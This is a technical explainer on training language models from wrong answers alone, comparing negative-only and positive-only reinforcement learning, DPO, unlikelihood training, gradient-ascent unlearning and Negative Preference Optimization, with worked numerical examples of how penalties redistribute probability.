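# Learning from negative examples alone in reinforcement learning for language models

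## What counts as learning from wrong answers alone

Negative-only training is a way of improving a language model by making wrong outputs less probable, without showing the model right outputs or rewarding it for producing them. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and adjusts its behavior based on a score. A penalty makes one answer less likely but doesn't specify what should replace it, so it isn't obvious that a model should get better at anything this way.

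### Policies, rollouts and verifiers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The model draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives each available action a probability is called a policy. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a paper on replacing human raters with AI ones, treats the prompt plus everything the model has written so far as the state, and the next token as the action. In its setup, the reward is zero until the answer is complete.

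A rollout is one complete output that the model produces during training. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a rollout of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. A policy over tokens is therefore also a policy over whole answers, and lowering the probability of an answer requires lowering the probability of at least one of its tokens.

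A verifier is a program or model that marks a rollout as passed or failed. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two examples. In the first, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes out its working and puts its final answer in a box, and the verifier extracts the number and compares it with 77. In the second, the prompt asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the verifier runs the model's code on a few inputs whose correct outputs are known. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, also describes verifiers that are language models, which judge the response against a reference answer.

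### From a mark to an update

The simplest rule for turning marks into learning is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For each rollout it makes this change:

change in parameters ∝ weight × gradient of log π(output | prompt)

Here π is the policy, and the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. The gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make this output more likely. A positive weight moves them in that direction, and a negative weight moves them in the opposite direction. The probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum and the gradient has one term per token. In the plain version, every token of a rollout gets the same weight, so the sound steps of a failed answer get the same penalty as the bad one.

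The sign of the weight depends on which marks the verifier gives and whether the trainer subtracts a baseline. Suppose the verifier gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the trainer uses the raw mark as the weight, a failed rollout has weight zero and the model learns only from its successes. If the trainer first subtracts a baseline, say an average mark of 0.5, the same failure has weight −0.5 and the update pushes the model away from it. Marks of +1 and −1 give failures a negative weight without a baseline. Researchers call the weight after such adjustments the advantage. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, computes it by comparing each rollout with the others for the same prompt.

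Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) samples several answers to each prompt, marks them with a verifier, updates the model using those marks, and repeats. This training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just produced rather than from a fixed collection. The wrong answers it trains on therefore change as the model changes. Once an error becomes rare, it stops appearing among the sampled answers and is no longer penalized.

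### The definition

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split the RLVR objective into two halves and trained models on each separately. Positive sample reinforcement (PSR) uses only rollouts with a reward of +1, and negative sample reinforcement (NSR) uses only those with a reward of −1. NSR is the simplest form of negative-only training because it gives every failed rollout a weight of −1 and every passed rollout a weight of 0.

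Training is negative-only when its updates lower the probability of wrong outputs and never directly raise the probability of a right one. Right answers can still gain probability indirectly, because probabilities add up to one and whatever a wrong answer loses must go to other answers, which may include right ones. The definition excludes any term in the update that singles out a right answer and raises its probability.

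The definition concerns updates because PSR and NSR have the same goal. Suppose the model answers the prime-number question with 77, the right answer, with probability 0.5, 75 with probability 0.3 (it forgot the 2) and 78 with probability 0.2 (it counted 1 as a prime). The wrong answers have a total probability of 0.5, and lowering that total is the same as raising the probability of 77. If training could take every possible output into account at once, PSR and NSR would change the model identically. In practice, training uses a small sample, which was 8 rollouts per prompt in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. PSR raises the probability of the right solutions in that sample, while NSR lowers the probability of the wrong ones. Over many steps, the two can produce quite different models.

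The name "negative reinforcement" can be confusing because psychologists would call NSR "punishment", their word for making a behaviour less frequent by attaching a bad consequence to it. They use "reinforcement" for anything that makes a behaviour more frequent. Negative reinforcement does this by taking away something unpleasant, as when a seat-belt alarm stops once the driver buckles up.

### What the definition leaves out

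Ordinary RLVR rewards correct answers as well as penalizing wrong ones, and even a small reward for success puts a method outside the definition. Zhu and colleagues also propose Weighted-REINFORCE, which multiplies the reward for correct answers by 0.1. It weights penalties more heavily, but it is not negative-only because it still rewards correct answers.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is easier to mistake for negative-only training, since it too pushes bad answers down. Its data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. The loss on a pair, which training tries to reduce, is

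−log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before training began. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting that governs how closely the model stays to the reference. At the start the two models agree, the bracket is zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. With β at 1, suppose the chosen answer then doubles in probability and the rejected one halves. The bracket becomes log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss drops to about 0.22.

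Lambert shows that the gradient of the DPO loss has one term that raises the probability of the chosen answer and another that lowers the probability of the rejected one, so every pair supplies a better answer along with a worse one. Lambert notes that in practice the probability of both answers can fall, with the rejected one falling further. DPO is still not negative-only, because the chosen answer helps set the direction of each step. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, place DPO in the same family as unlikelihood training, an earlier technique whose loss, as they write it, also combines a reward for good text with a penalty on bad text.

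Another common approach is to correct the wrong answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes a strategy in which a teacher rewrites a failed solution into a correct one and the model trains on the rewritten version. The model therefore learns from a right answer, although that answer was made from a wrong one.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained a separate copy of a model to make wrong answers more likely, then scored each candidate answer by subtracting this copy's log-probability from that of a second model. In one version, the second model was the untouched base model, so wrong answers were the only training data. However, no update lowered the probability of a wrong answer, since the subtraction happens when the system chooses an answer. The combined system cannot easily generate text, so Hamdan and Yuret tested it only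 on multiple-choice questions. It shows that a model can learn something useful from wrong answers without being penalised for them, but this differs from negative-only training.

### Where the wrong answers come from

The wrong answers can come from a fixed list compiled in advance. The list might contain rejected answers from old preference pairs, or passages that a developer wants the model to stop reproducing, which is the aim of a field called unlearning. A fixed list is easy to reuse, but it does not change as the model changes, so training can keep penalising answers the model would no longer give.

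The model's own failed rollouts always reflect its current behavior. Zhu and colleagues sampled 8 rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts at a time, giving 8,192 outputs to mark, and their NSR runs discarded the correct ones. The verifier had the answer key, so right answers were available, but the researchers withheld them from training to isolate the effect of the penalty.

Partial checks are a third source of wrong answers, for settings where no answer key exists. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) use checks that can show an answer is wrong but not that it is right. Their examples are the few public tests that come with a programming problem, the stated constraints of a logic puzzle, and a language model told to look for errors. Code that fails a public test has a bug, but code that passes may still have one that the tests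 miss. Xu and colleagues apply these checks to fresh rollouts, so their wrong answers come from the current model, as Zhu and colleagues' did, but a pass is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

### Why anyone would leave the successes out

The simplest reason to learn from wrong answers alone is that nobody can supply the right ones, or not at a reasonable price. Xu and colleagues point out that in open-ended scientific work, certifying an answer can be as hard as finding it. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a position paper, makes a much broader claim. It argues that specifying what to avoid is more efficient because errors are discrete and can be listed, whereas good responses are continuous and depend on context. This claim is broader than its evidence supports. It is plausible for tact or safety, but it fits arithmetic badly, where one number is right and infinitely many are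 wrong. Yet the paper's leading evidence, Zhu and colleagues' result, comes from mathematics problems.

A second reason is that the marks for success may be unreliable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks, in which 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These errors do not average out over many attempts, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time, and ordinary RLVR rewards it each time. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that mathematics verifiers typically ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer.

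If a verifier mistakenly accepts a wrong answer, negative-only training neither rewards nor penalizes that answer. Rejecting a right answer because the verifier misread its format is more dangerous, since the update makes the right answer less likely and there are no rewards for other correct answers to offset this.

The remaining reason is variety, which researchers measure in two ways. Entropy describes how spread out the model's probabilities are at a given step:

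H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. With logarithms to base 2, four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits. If one token has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, and the model will write nearly the same thing every time.

Rewarding successes tends to lower entropy. Suppose a problem has an algebraic solution and a geometric one, and the few rollouts that pass all happen to use algebra. The reward makes the algebraic solution more likely and everything else less likely, including the geometric solution. The next batch then contains more algebra, which is rewarded again. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that entropy fell quickly under positive-only training and stayed high under negative-only training, although they conclude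 that a model needs both.

Pass@k measures variety by its usefulness. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number n, count the c right ones, and compute for each problem

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n would all be wrong.

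One model can beat another on pass@1 and lose to it on pass@4. Suppose two models each give 8 answers to each of two problems. The first model gets problem one right all 8 times and problem two never, so its pass@1 and pass@4 are both 0.5. The second model gets each problem right 2 times out of 8, so its pass@1 is 0.25. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose 4 of its 8 answers to a problem, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only wrong answers, so its pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The first model is better for a user who wants a single answer, and the second is better if a verifier can pick the right answer out of several. Zhu and colleagues treat pass@k at large k as a sign of the limits of a model's reasoning. That interpretation needs some care on questions with few possible answers, where repeated guessing also scores well.

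### Two borderline cases

Many training methods keep the model close to a reference model, usually with a KL penalty, a term that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the reference model's. If updates against wrong answers push a right answer below its original probability, the KL penalty will pull it back up. The penalty would do the same for a wrong answer, but the definition excludes any upward push on a right answer. Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem by training NSR without a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues use a reference model only to set the size of each downward push, which shrinks once a wrong answer has dropped well below its original probability. Their reference model never pushes anything up. Both uses of a reference model add information that the wrong answers do not contain, and experiments are needed to determine how much of the improvement comes from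 that information.

Xu and colleagues' method raises the other difficulty too. It samples 16 rollouts per prompt and multiplies the penalty on each failure by the share of the 16 that passed the check. If 4 pass, each failure gets a quarter of the full penalty, and if none pass, the method skips the prompt. The passing rollouts get no reward and contribute no gradient, so the method technically meets the definition of negative-only training. But a trainer who had only wrong answers could not compute the penalties, because they depend on how many rollouts passed.

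## Where the probability goes when an answer is penalised

When training penalises an answer, the softmax determines how much of the lost probability each other answer gains.

### The gradient for one penalised token

Let z_v be the logit of token v at some step and π_v its probability. The softmax sets

π_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model drew token y, the log-probability of that token is

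log π_y = z_y − log Σ exp(z)

Raising z_y increases the first term at a rate of 1 and the second at a rate of π_y, so log π_y grows at a rate of 1 − π_y. Raising the logit of some other token v affects only the second term, so log π_y falls at a rate of π_v. REINFORCE with a weight of −1 moves every logit against these rates. With a step of size η:

z_y changes by −η(1 − π_y)

z_v changes by +ηπ_v, for every other token v

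The changes add up to zero, and the most likely of the other tokens gain the most. The formula treats each logit as independently adjustable. In a real model, all the logits depend on shared weights, so an update at one position also changes the logits at other positions and for other prompts.

As a worked example, we can treat four complete answers as single tokens, where A and D are wrong and B and C are right. Penalising A with a step of size 1 lowers its logit by 0.5 and raises those of B, C and D by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Rewarding B instead raises its logit by 0.7 and lowers those of A, C and D by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. In both cases, each new probability is the old one multiplied by the exponential of its logit change, then rescaled so that the four add up to one.

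| | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) | D (wrong) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After penalising A | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| After rewarding B | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

The reward raises accuracy more in this one step, but it lowers the probability of C, which is also right. The penalty raises the probability of both right answers, B and C, and of the wrong answer D. B's logit rises more than C's, so B goes from three times as likely as C to 3.7 times as likely.

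The update that penalises an answer doesn't depend on which of the remaining answers are right. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.5, another wrong answer 0.4 and the right answer 0.1. Penalising the first error changes these to about 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11. The first error lost 0.20, and 0.19 of that went to the second error. If the model then samples the second error and training penalises that too, the probabilities become 0.44, 0.43 and 0.13, so the first error regains much of what it lost. The right answer gains only a little each time.

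### The loss on paper and the loss in the code

Zhu and colleagues derive a slightly different rule because they analyse a loss that uses the probability itself rather than its logarithm. The derivative of π_y is π_y times the derivative of log π_y, so every logit change gains a factor of π_y. The penalised logit falls in proportion to π_y(1 − π_y), and each other logit rises in proportion to π_yπ_v. The extra factor halves the step for a token with probability 0.5 and makes it a hundred times smaller for a token with probability 0.01.

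The actual training loss uses the ratio π_y/π_old, where π_old is the token's probability when the model sampled it. At the first update after sampling, the ratio is 1 and its derivative equals that of log π_y, so the extra factor of π_y disappears. Dropping this factor is also correct in theory, because likely answers are already sampled more often and multiplying by π_y would count their probability twice.

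Zhu and colleagues claim, based on their formula, that NSR has three useful properties. All three still hold after the change of loss, with some qualifications.

They argue that NSR preserves what the model is most confident about, such as ordinary grammar that appears in a wrong solution. This depends on the factor 1 − π_y, which both losses contain, where π_y is the probability of the sampled token. When a token with probability 0.99 is penalised, its logit falls by only 0.01 in a step of size 1. If the choice of token at that position has no effect on success, the logit doesn't change on average. It falls by 0.01 in 99 failures out of 100 and rises by 0.99 in the other one, when a different token is sampled and penalised.

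Their claim that probability moves towards alternatives the model already favours also holds, because the penalty raises each alternative token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. Whether this helps depends on which alternatives the model favours. In the three-answer example, it favoured another wrong answer.

The remaining property is that updates stop once the model no longer makes an error. This happens because training uses fresh rollouts, whatever the form of the loss. It has limits in practice, because Zhu and colleagues report that performance declines noticeably when NSR continues for hundreds of steps.

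The loss in the analysis barely penalises tokens that are already unlikely, while the loss in the code penalises them at nearly full strength. The stronger penalty is a problem mainly when the wrong answers come from a fixed list.

### Two objectives that differ by a constant

PSR and NSR have the same goal. If p is the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly, PSR maximises p and NSR minimises 1 − p. The two objectives differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient.

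It is less obvious that the updates agree, because PSR computes its update from right answers and NSR from wrong ones. The proof starts from the average of the gradient of log π over all possible outputs, with each output weighted by its probability. This average is zero. The probability π times the gradient of log π is the gradient of π, and the probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero. Now let s be the average gradient over right answers and f the average over wrong ones. Then

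p·s + (1 − p)·f = 0

The expected PSR update is p·s, and the expected NSR update is −(1 − p)·f. By the equation above, they are equal. The four-answer example confirms this:

| Method | Answer drawn | Chance | Change to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSR | A | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| NSR | D | 0.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| NSR | average over all draws | | −0.20 | +0.18 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
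| PSR | B | 0.3 | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| PSR | C | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| PSR | average over all draws | | −0.20 | +0.18 | +0.06 | −0.04 |

The two methods have identical averages, counting the draws on which a method makes no update, even though no single draw under one method matches a draw under the other.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove that if a method for training language models gives right answers a weight of b and wrong answers a weight of a, its objective depends only on the difference b − a. PSR uses weights of 1 and 0, and NSR uses 0 and −1, so the difference is 1 for both.

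*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to sort published training methods by their objectives. Several methods that look different all maximise the plain success rate and differ only in their baseline. If a pass is marked 1 and a failure 0, PSR has a baseline of 0 and NSR has a baseline of 1, which turns a pass into 0 and a failure into −1. Weighted-REINFORCE, which keeps a tenth of the reward for success, has a baseline of about 0.91.

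The identity also implies that individual failures are most informative when the model seldom fails. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, failures outnumber successes by 19 to 1, and the average gradient from a failure is only a nineteenth as large as the average gradient from a success. At a success rate of 95%, it is 19 times as large.

### Why the trained models differ anyway

In practice, entropy still falls much faster under PSR than under NSR. The equality holds for the gradients of whole answers, averaged over every possible output and computed from the current model, but real training departs from all three conditions.

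With 8 rollouts per prompt and a success rate of 5%, about 66% of groups contain no right answer. PSR skips those prompts, while NSR almost always has something to penalise. This difference would average out over batches if the model stayed the same, but each update changes the probabilities the next batch is sampled from.

A single step in the four-answer example shows the effect. The entropy starts at 1.685 bits. A step of size 1 along the exact average logit update, which is the same for both methods, raises it to about 1.74 bits. If training instead draws one answer and updates on that alone, the entropy averaged over all possible draws rises to 1.705 bits under NSR and falls to 1.675 bits under PSR.

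A corollary in *EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) states that, with binary rewards and advantages that average zero, training only on positive samples lowers entropy and training only on negative samples raises it. This cannot be true in general of expected on-policy updates, because the two expected updates point in the same direction, and in the example both raise entropy. The claim describes sampled updates better, though even there the result depends on which answer is penalised. Penalising A raises the entropy to 1.78 bits, but penalising the unlikely answer D lowers it to 1.40. Tang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they changed the weights of individual tokens in failed rollouts. Heavier penalties raised entropy when applied to likely tokens and reduced it when applied to unlikely ones.

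Larger steps make such effects larger. In *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, Suk and Duan (2025) prove that the change in the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), can deviate from the change predicted from the gradient by an amount that grows with the square of the step size. They also construct a problem in which every update points in a good direction, but the steps are so large that the success rate falls with each update and approaches zero.

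**The baseline and early commitment.** Researchers usually subtract a baseline to reduce noise in the updates, but Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that it has other effects too. Their main example has three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a policy that initially picks the best action only about 0.6% of the time. They compared two baselines, one 0.5 above the noise-minimising value and one 0.5 below it, so that both produced equally noisy updates.

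With the low baseline, most actions the policy tried got a positive weight and became more likely, whether or not they were good. The policy soon settled on one action, which in some runs was the action worth 0.7. With the high baseline, trying an action tended to make it less likely, so the policy kept trying others. All 15 runs reached the best action, though progress could be slower. Chung and colleagues call these behaviours committal and non-committal. Their proofs that a policy can get stuck apply to the natural policy gradient, which takes much larger steps for rare actions, but they saw similar behaviour with ordinary gradients. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) supports their view that noise is not the whole explanation. It finds that a baseline equal to the expected reward helps mainly by making updates less aggressive.

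PSR has the lowest baseline in the range and NSR the highest. With a reliable verifier, PSR never rewards a wrong answer, so it cannot commit to an error as Chung and colleagues' policies did. It can still commit to one right answer at the expense of another, as with the algebraic and geometric solutions described earlier. Suppose a model has two right answers, each with probability 0.5, and makes no errors. NSR leaves these probabilities unchanged. PSR rewards whichever answer is sampled, and one step of size 1 raises that answer's probability to 0.73 and lowers the other's to 0.27. The expected gradient at the start was zero, so this shift is due entirely to chance.

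Zhu and colleagues' version of PSR gives every right rollout a weight of +1, so it keeps updating on prompts the model already solves every time. *UloRL* (2025) points to a similar cause for the loss of entropy, which is further training on very high-probability tokens in right answers. With those tokens left out of the updates, entropy rose instead of falling in all three models tested.

Zhu and colleagues divide each batch of rollouts into smaller batches and update the model on each in turn. After the first update, the remaining rollouts come from a slightly older version of the model, so the equality no longer holds exactly. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that in this situation a positive baseline, such as the one NSR implies, pushes the model away from the distribution that produced the samples, while a negative baseline pulls the model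 towards it.

Clipping limits how far the model can move on old samples. In Zhu and colleagues' runs, NSR stops penalising a token once its probability has fallen 20% below its value at sampling, and PSR stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by 20%. A wrong token that starts at 0.5 can therefore lose about 0.1 before the penalty stops, while a right token that starts at 0.05 can gain only about 0.01. The clip applies only to sampled tokens, so it doesn't directly limit how much probability an unsampled token can gain when another token is penalised.

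Zhu and colleagues' loss divides each answer's total by its length T. This has the same effect as using rewards and penalties of size 1/T, so the PSR and NSR objectives now differ by the average value of 1/T instead of by a constant. That average is larger when answers are short, so PSR favours short answers in a way that NSR does not. Under NSR, each token in a failed 2,000-token solution gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a failed 200-token solution.

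Tang and colleagues found that responses became shorter under positive-only training and longer under negative-only training. Their explanation is that positive training rewards the most efficient path to an answer. Averaging over length would have a similar effect, but their method's stated objective sums over tokens without dividing by length, so averaging may have played no part in their results.

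Most tokens in the vocabulary don't appear in a given batch. Each success pushes their logits down slightly, and each failure pushes them up. Decugis and colleagues show that these pushes cancel when the positive and negative weights in a group add up to zero. Negative-only training has no successes to cancel the upward push.

With plain gradient descent, penalising an answer barely raises very unlikely tokens. A token with probability 0.00001 gains only about 0.00001 in a step of size 1. But most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Decugis and colleagues calculate that, under Adam, all the unsampled tokens move by about the same amount, however unlikely they are. This weakens Zhu and colleagues' claim that the model's existing preferences guide the redistribution, because among very rare tokens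 those preferences have little influence on the size of the step.

Decugis and colleagues tested the effect by strengthening the penalties on failures while keeping the rewards for success. Stronger penalties raised entropy, but across their runs higher entropy tended to go with less varied outputs. In a 7-billion-parameter model, strong penalties also made the updates collapse towards a single direction that was the same for every prompt, so the updates no longer carried information about what separated right answers from wrong ones. These runs all included some reward for success, and none of the studies removes the possible causes one at a time from a negative-only run, so it is unclear how much each cause contributes to the difference between PSR and NSR.

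### How a penalty differs from an entropy bonus

Because NSR keeps entropy high, it might seem to be a roundabout version of an entropy bonus, a term that many training methods add to reward the policy for spreading out its probabilities. The two have different gradients. Zhu and colleagues show that an entropy bonus changes the logit of token v in proportion to

−π_v(log π_v + H)

where H is the entropy, here with natural logarithms. The average log-probability is −H, so the bonus lowers tokens whose log-probability is above average and raises those below it. The verifier's mark does not appear in the formula.

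In the example, a bonus with a step of size 1 changes the logits of A, B, C and D by −0.24, +0.01, +0.11 and +0.11. It barely changes B, the right answer with the highest probability, and gives the largest increases to C and D. The penalty on A gave its largest increase to B.

The difference is greater when the model already favours the right token. Suppose the right token has probability 0.9 and ten wrong ones have 0.01 each. The bonus lowers the right token's logit by about 0.40 and raises each wrong one by about 0.04. NSR changes nothing when the model draws the right token and the answer passes, and it raises the right token's logit by 0.9 when the model draws a wrong token and the answer fails.

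Zhu and colleagues criticise the entropy bonus for promoting implausible tokens. The penalty also promotes them, though by less, because it raises the logit of every token except the penalised one. If a token has probability 0.0001 and the entropy is the same as in the four-answer example, the bonus raises its logit by about 0.0008 and the penalty by about 0.0001. Adam could narrow this gap, because its rescaling removes much of the difference between small gradients and very small ones.

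An entropy bonus also needs a coefficient that sets its strength, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes tuning a fixed one as "notoriously brittle". Yang and colleagues note that low values fail to preserve exploration and high values harm performance. Zhu and colleagues used a small entropy bonus, with a coefficient of 0.0001, in both their NSR and PSR runs. The PSR runs still lost most of their entropy, so the bonus alone cannot explain why the NSR runs kept theirs.

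## Fixed lists of wrong answers and the need for a reference model

On-policy training stops penalising a wrong answer once the model rarely generates it. With a fixed list, the answer keeps reappearing in training and gets a nearly full penalty each time. Methods that learn from fixed lists need another way to stop penalising it, and most use a reference model.

### Penalising the same answer again and again

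In the four-answer example, B and C are right, and A and D are wrong. Suppose A is on a fixed list of wrong answers, and training penalises it repeatedly with steps of size 1.

| Penalties on A | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

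After three penalties, a model that trained on its own rollouts would produce A about once in 23 samples, but the fixed list still supplies A every time. From the fifth penalty on, each one lowers A's logit by almost 1 and raises B's by almost 1, which divides A's probability by about seven. Logits have no lower bound, so this can continue indefinitely.

The later penalties do nothing useful about A, but they keep moving probability from C to B. B is correct in this example. If it were wrong, five penalties on A would leave the model giving a different wrong answer 95% of the time.

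*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that in DPO, which trained on a fixed dataset, the updates against rejected answers had a steady direction and helped determine the model's final state, mostly late in training. The negative updates in PPO, an on-policy method, had no steady direction.

### The squeezing effect

Many lists contain answers that the model was never likely to give, because a person or another model wrote them. Penalising an unlikely answer can do harm at the very first step. In the example, one penalty on D, which starts at 0.10, has this effect:

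| | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) | D (wrong) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After penalising D | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

D loses 0.07, but A gains 0.10, and the difference comes from the two right answers. The penalty has made the model less accurate.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that a penalty always lowers the penalised output and always raises the most likely of the others. What happens to the rest depends on the probabilities. The softmax gradient gives a condition for very small steps. When training penalises y, another output v gains only if

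π_v + π_y > Σ π²

where the sum runs over all outputs. In the example the sum of squares is 0.36. A's own probability of 0.50 already exceeds that, so penalising A raises everything else. When training penalises D, another answer needs a probability above 0.26 to gain. C falls well short. B only just qualifies, and with a full step of size 1 it loses slightly.

The effect is stronger when the model is confident. If one token has probability 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each, the squared probabilities sum to 0.81. Penalising one of the ten then also lowers the probabilities of the other nine, and only the top token becomes more likely. This happens less often in on-policy training, which mostly samples likely outputs and therefore mostly penalises those.

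Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect by running DPO on small open models, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets. They tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text. Nearly all of these probabilities fell during DPO, including those of the chosen answers. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely token at each position of a chosen answer and added up the log-probabilities. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and they suggest that the concentration of probability on these tokens is why some models start repeating phrases after such training.

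To fix this, they trained the model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected answers before running DPO. That made the rejected answers more likely, so DPO was no longer penalizing improbable text. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one that had imitated only the chosen answers, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge.

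These experiments also rewarded chosen answers, so only the proof isolates the effect of the penalty. DPO already makes smaller updates on pairs that the model separates well. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, argues that this reduction is often too weak when the rejected answer is easy to avoid.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training in 2019 to stop language models from repeating themselves. The wrong tokens were words that had already appeared in the text. For each wrong token y, the penalty part of the loss is

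−log(1 − π_y)

This is zero when the token has no probability and grows without limit as its probability approaches one. A step of size η lowers the token's logit by ηπ_y, whereas a plain penalty on log π_y lowers it by η(1 − π_y). The two are mirror images:

| Probability of the penalised token | Drop under unlikelihood | Drop under a plain penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
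| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Unlikelihood training stops lowering a token's probability once the token is rare, so it needs no reference model. However, its largest penalties fall on tokens with probabilities near one, which in a wrong answer are often ordinary grammar. Tuan and Wang give these large negative gradients as one reason why a model's language breaks easily after unlikelihood training. The full method also rewards good text, which offsets some of the damage but means that the method is not negative-only training.

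### Gradient ascent and its collapse

Ordinary language-model training minimises −log π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y the text to imitate. Gradient ascent flips the sign and minimises

log π(y | x)

for each answer y on the list. This is the plain penalty in the table above, and it has no minimum. The loss is −4.6 when the answer has probability 0.01 and −13.8 when it has probability 0.000001, so training can always lower it further.

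Most of the evidence comes from unlearning, where a developer tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. They wanted it to behave as if it had never seen those authors, so they compared it with a model trained only on the others.

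With gradient ascent alone, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, while the model's general performance quickly fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, forgetting was best at the sixth update and then declined sharply. Stopping early can help, but they found no pattern that a developer could use to decide when to stop.

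Standard scores can make the collapse look like success. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and asked it what the parents of one invented author did for a living. The model just repeated the word "always". Three common measures of remaining knowledge all gave 0.00, the best possible score.

The collapse spreads to other prompts because all the answers depend on the same weights. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Garg and colleagues proved that gradient ascent drives logits towards infinity, while weights and gradients grow without bound.

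### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues derived Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) from DPO by deleting the chosen answer from the loss. What remains, with a constant factor, is

(2/β) log(1 + [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]^β)

where π₀ is the reference model, usually the model before unlearning. Let Δ be log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x), the amount by which the answer's log-probability has changed. The gradient of NPO is the gradient of log π(y | x) multiplied by

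2σ(βΔ)

so NPO is gradient ascent with a weight that fades as the answer drops below its reference probability. The setting β controls how quickly it fades.

| π / π₀ | Δ | Weight with β = 1 | Weight with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.3 | 1.82 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.00005 | −10 | 0.0001 | 0.54 |
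| 2 × 10⁻²² | −50 | almost 0 | 0.01 |

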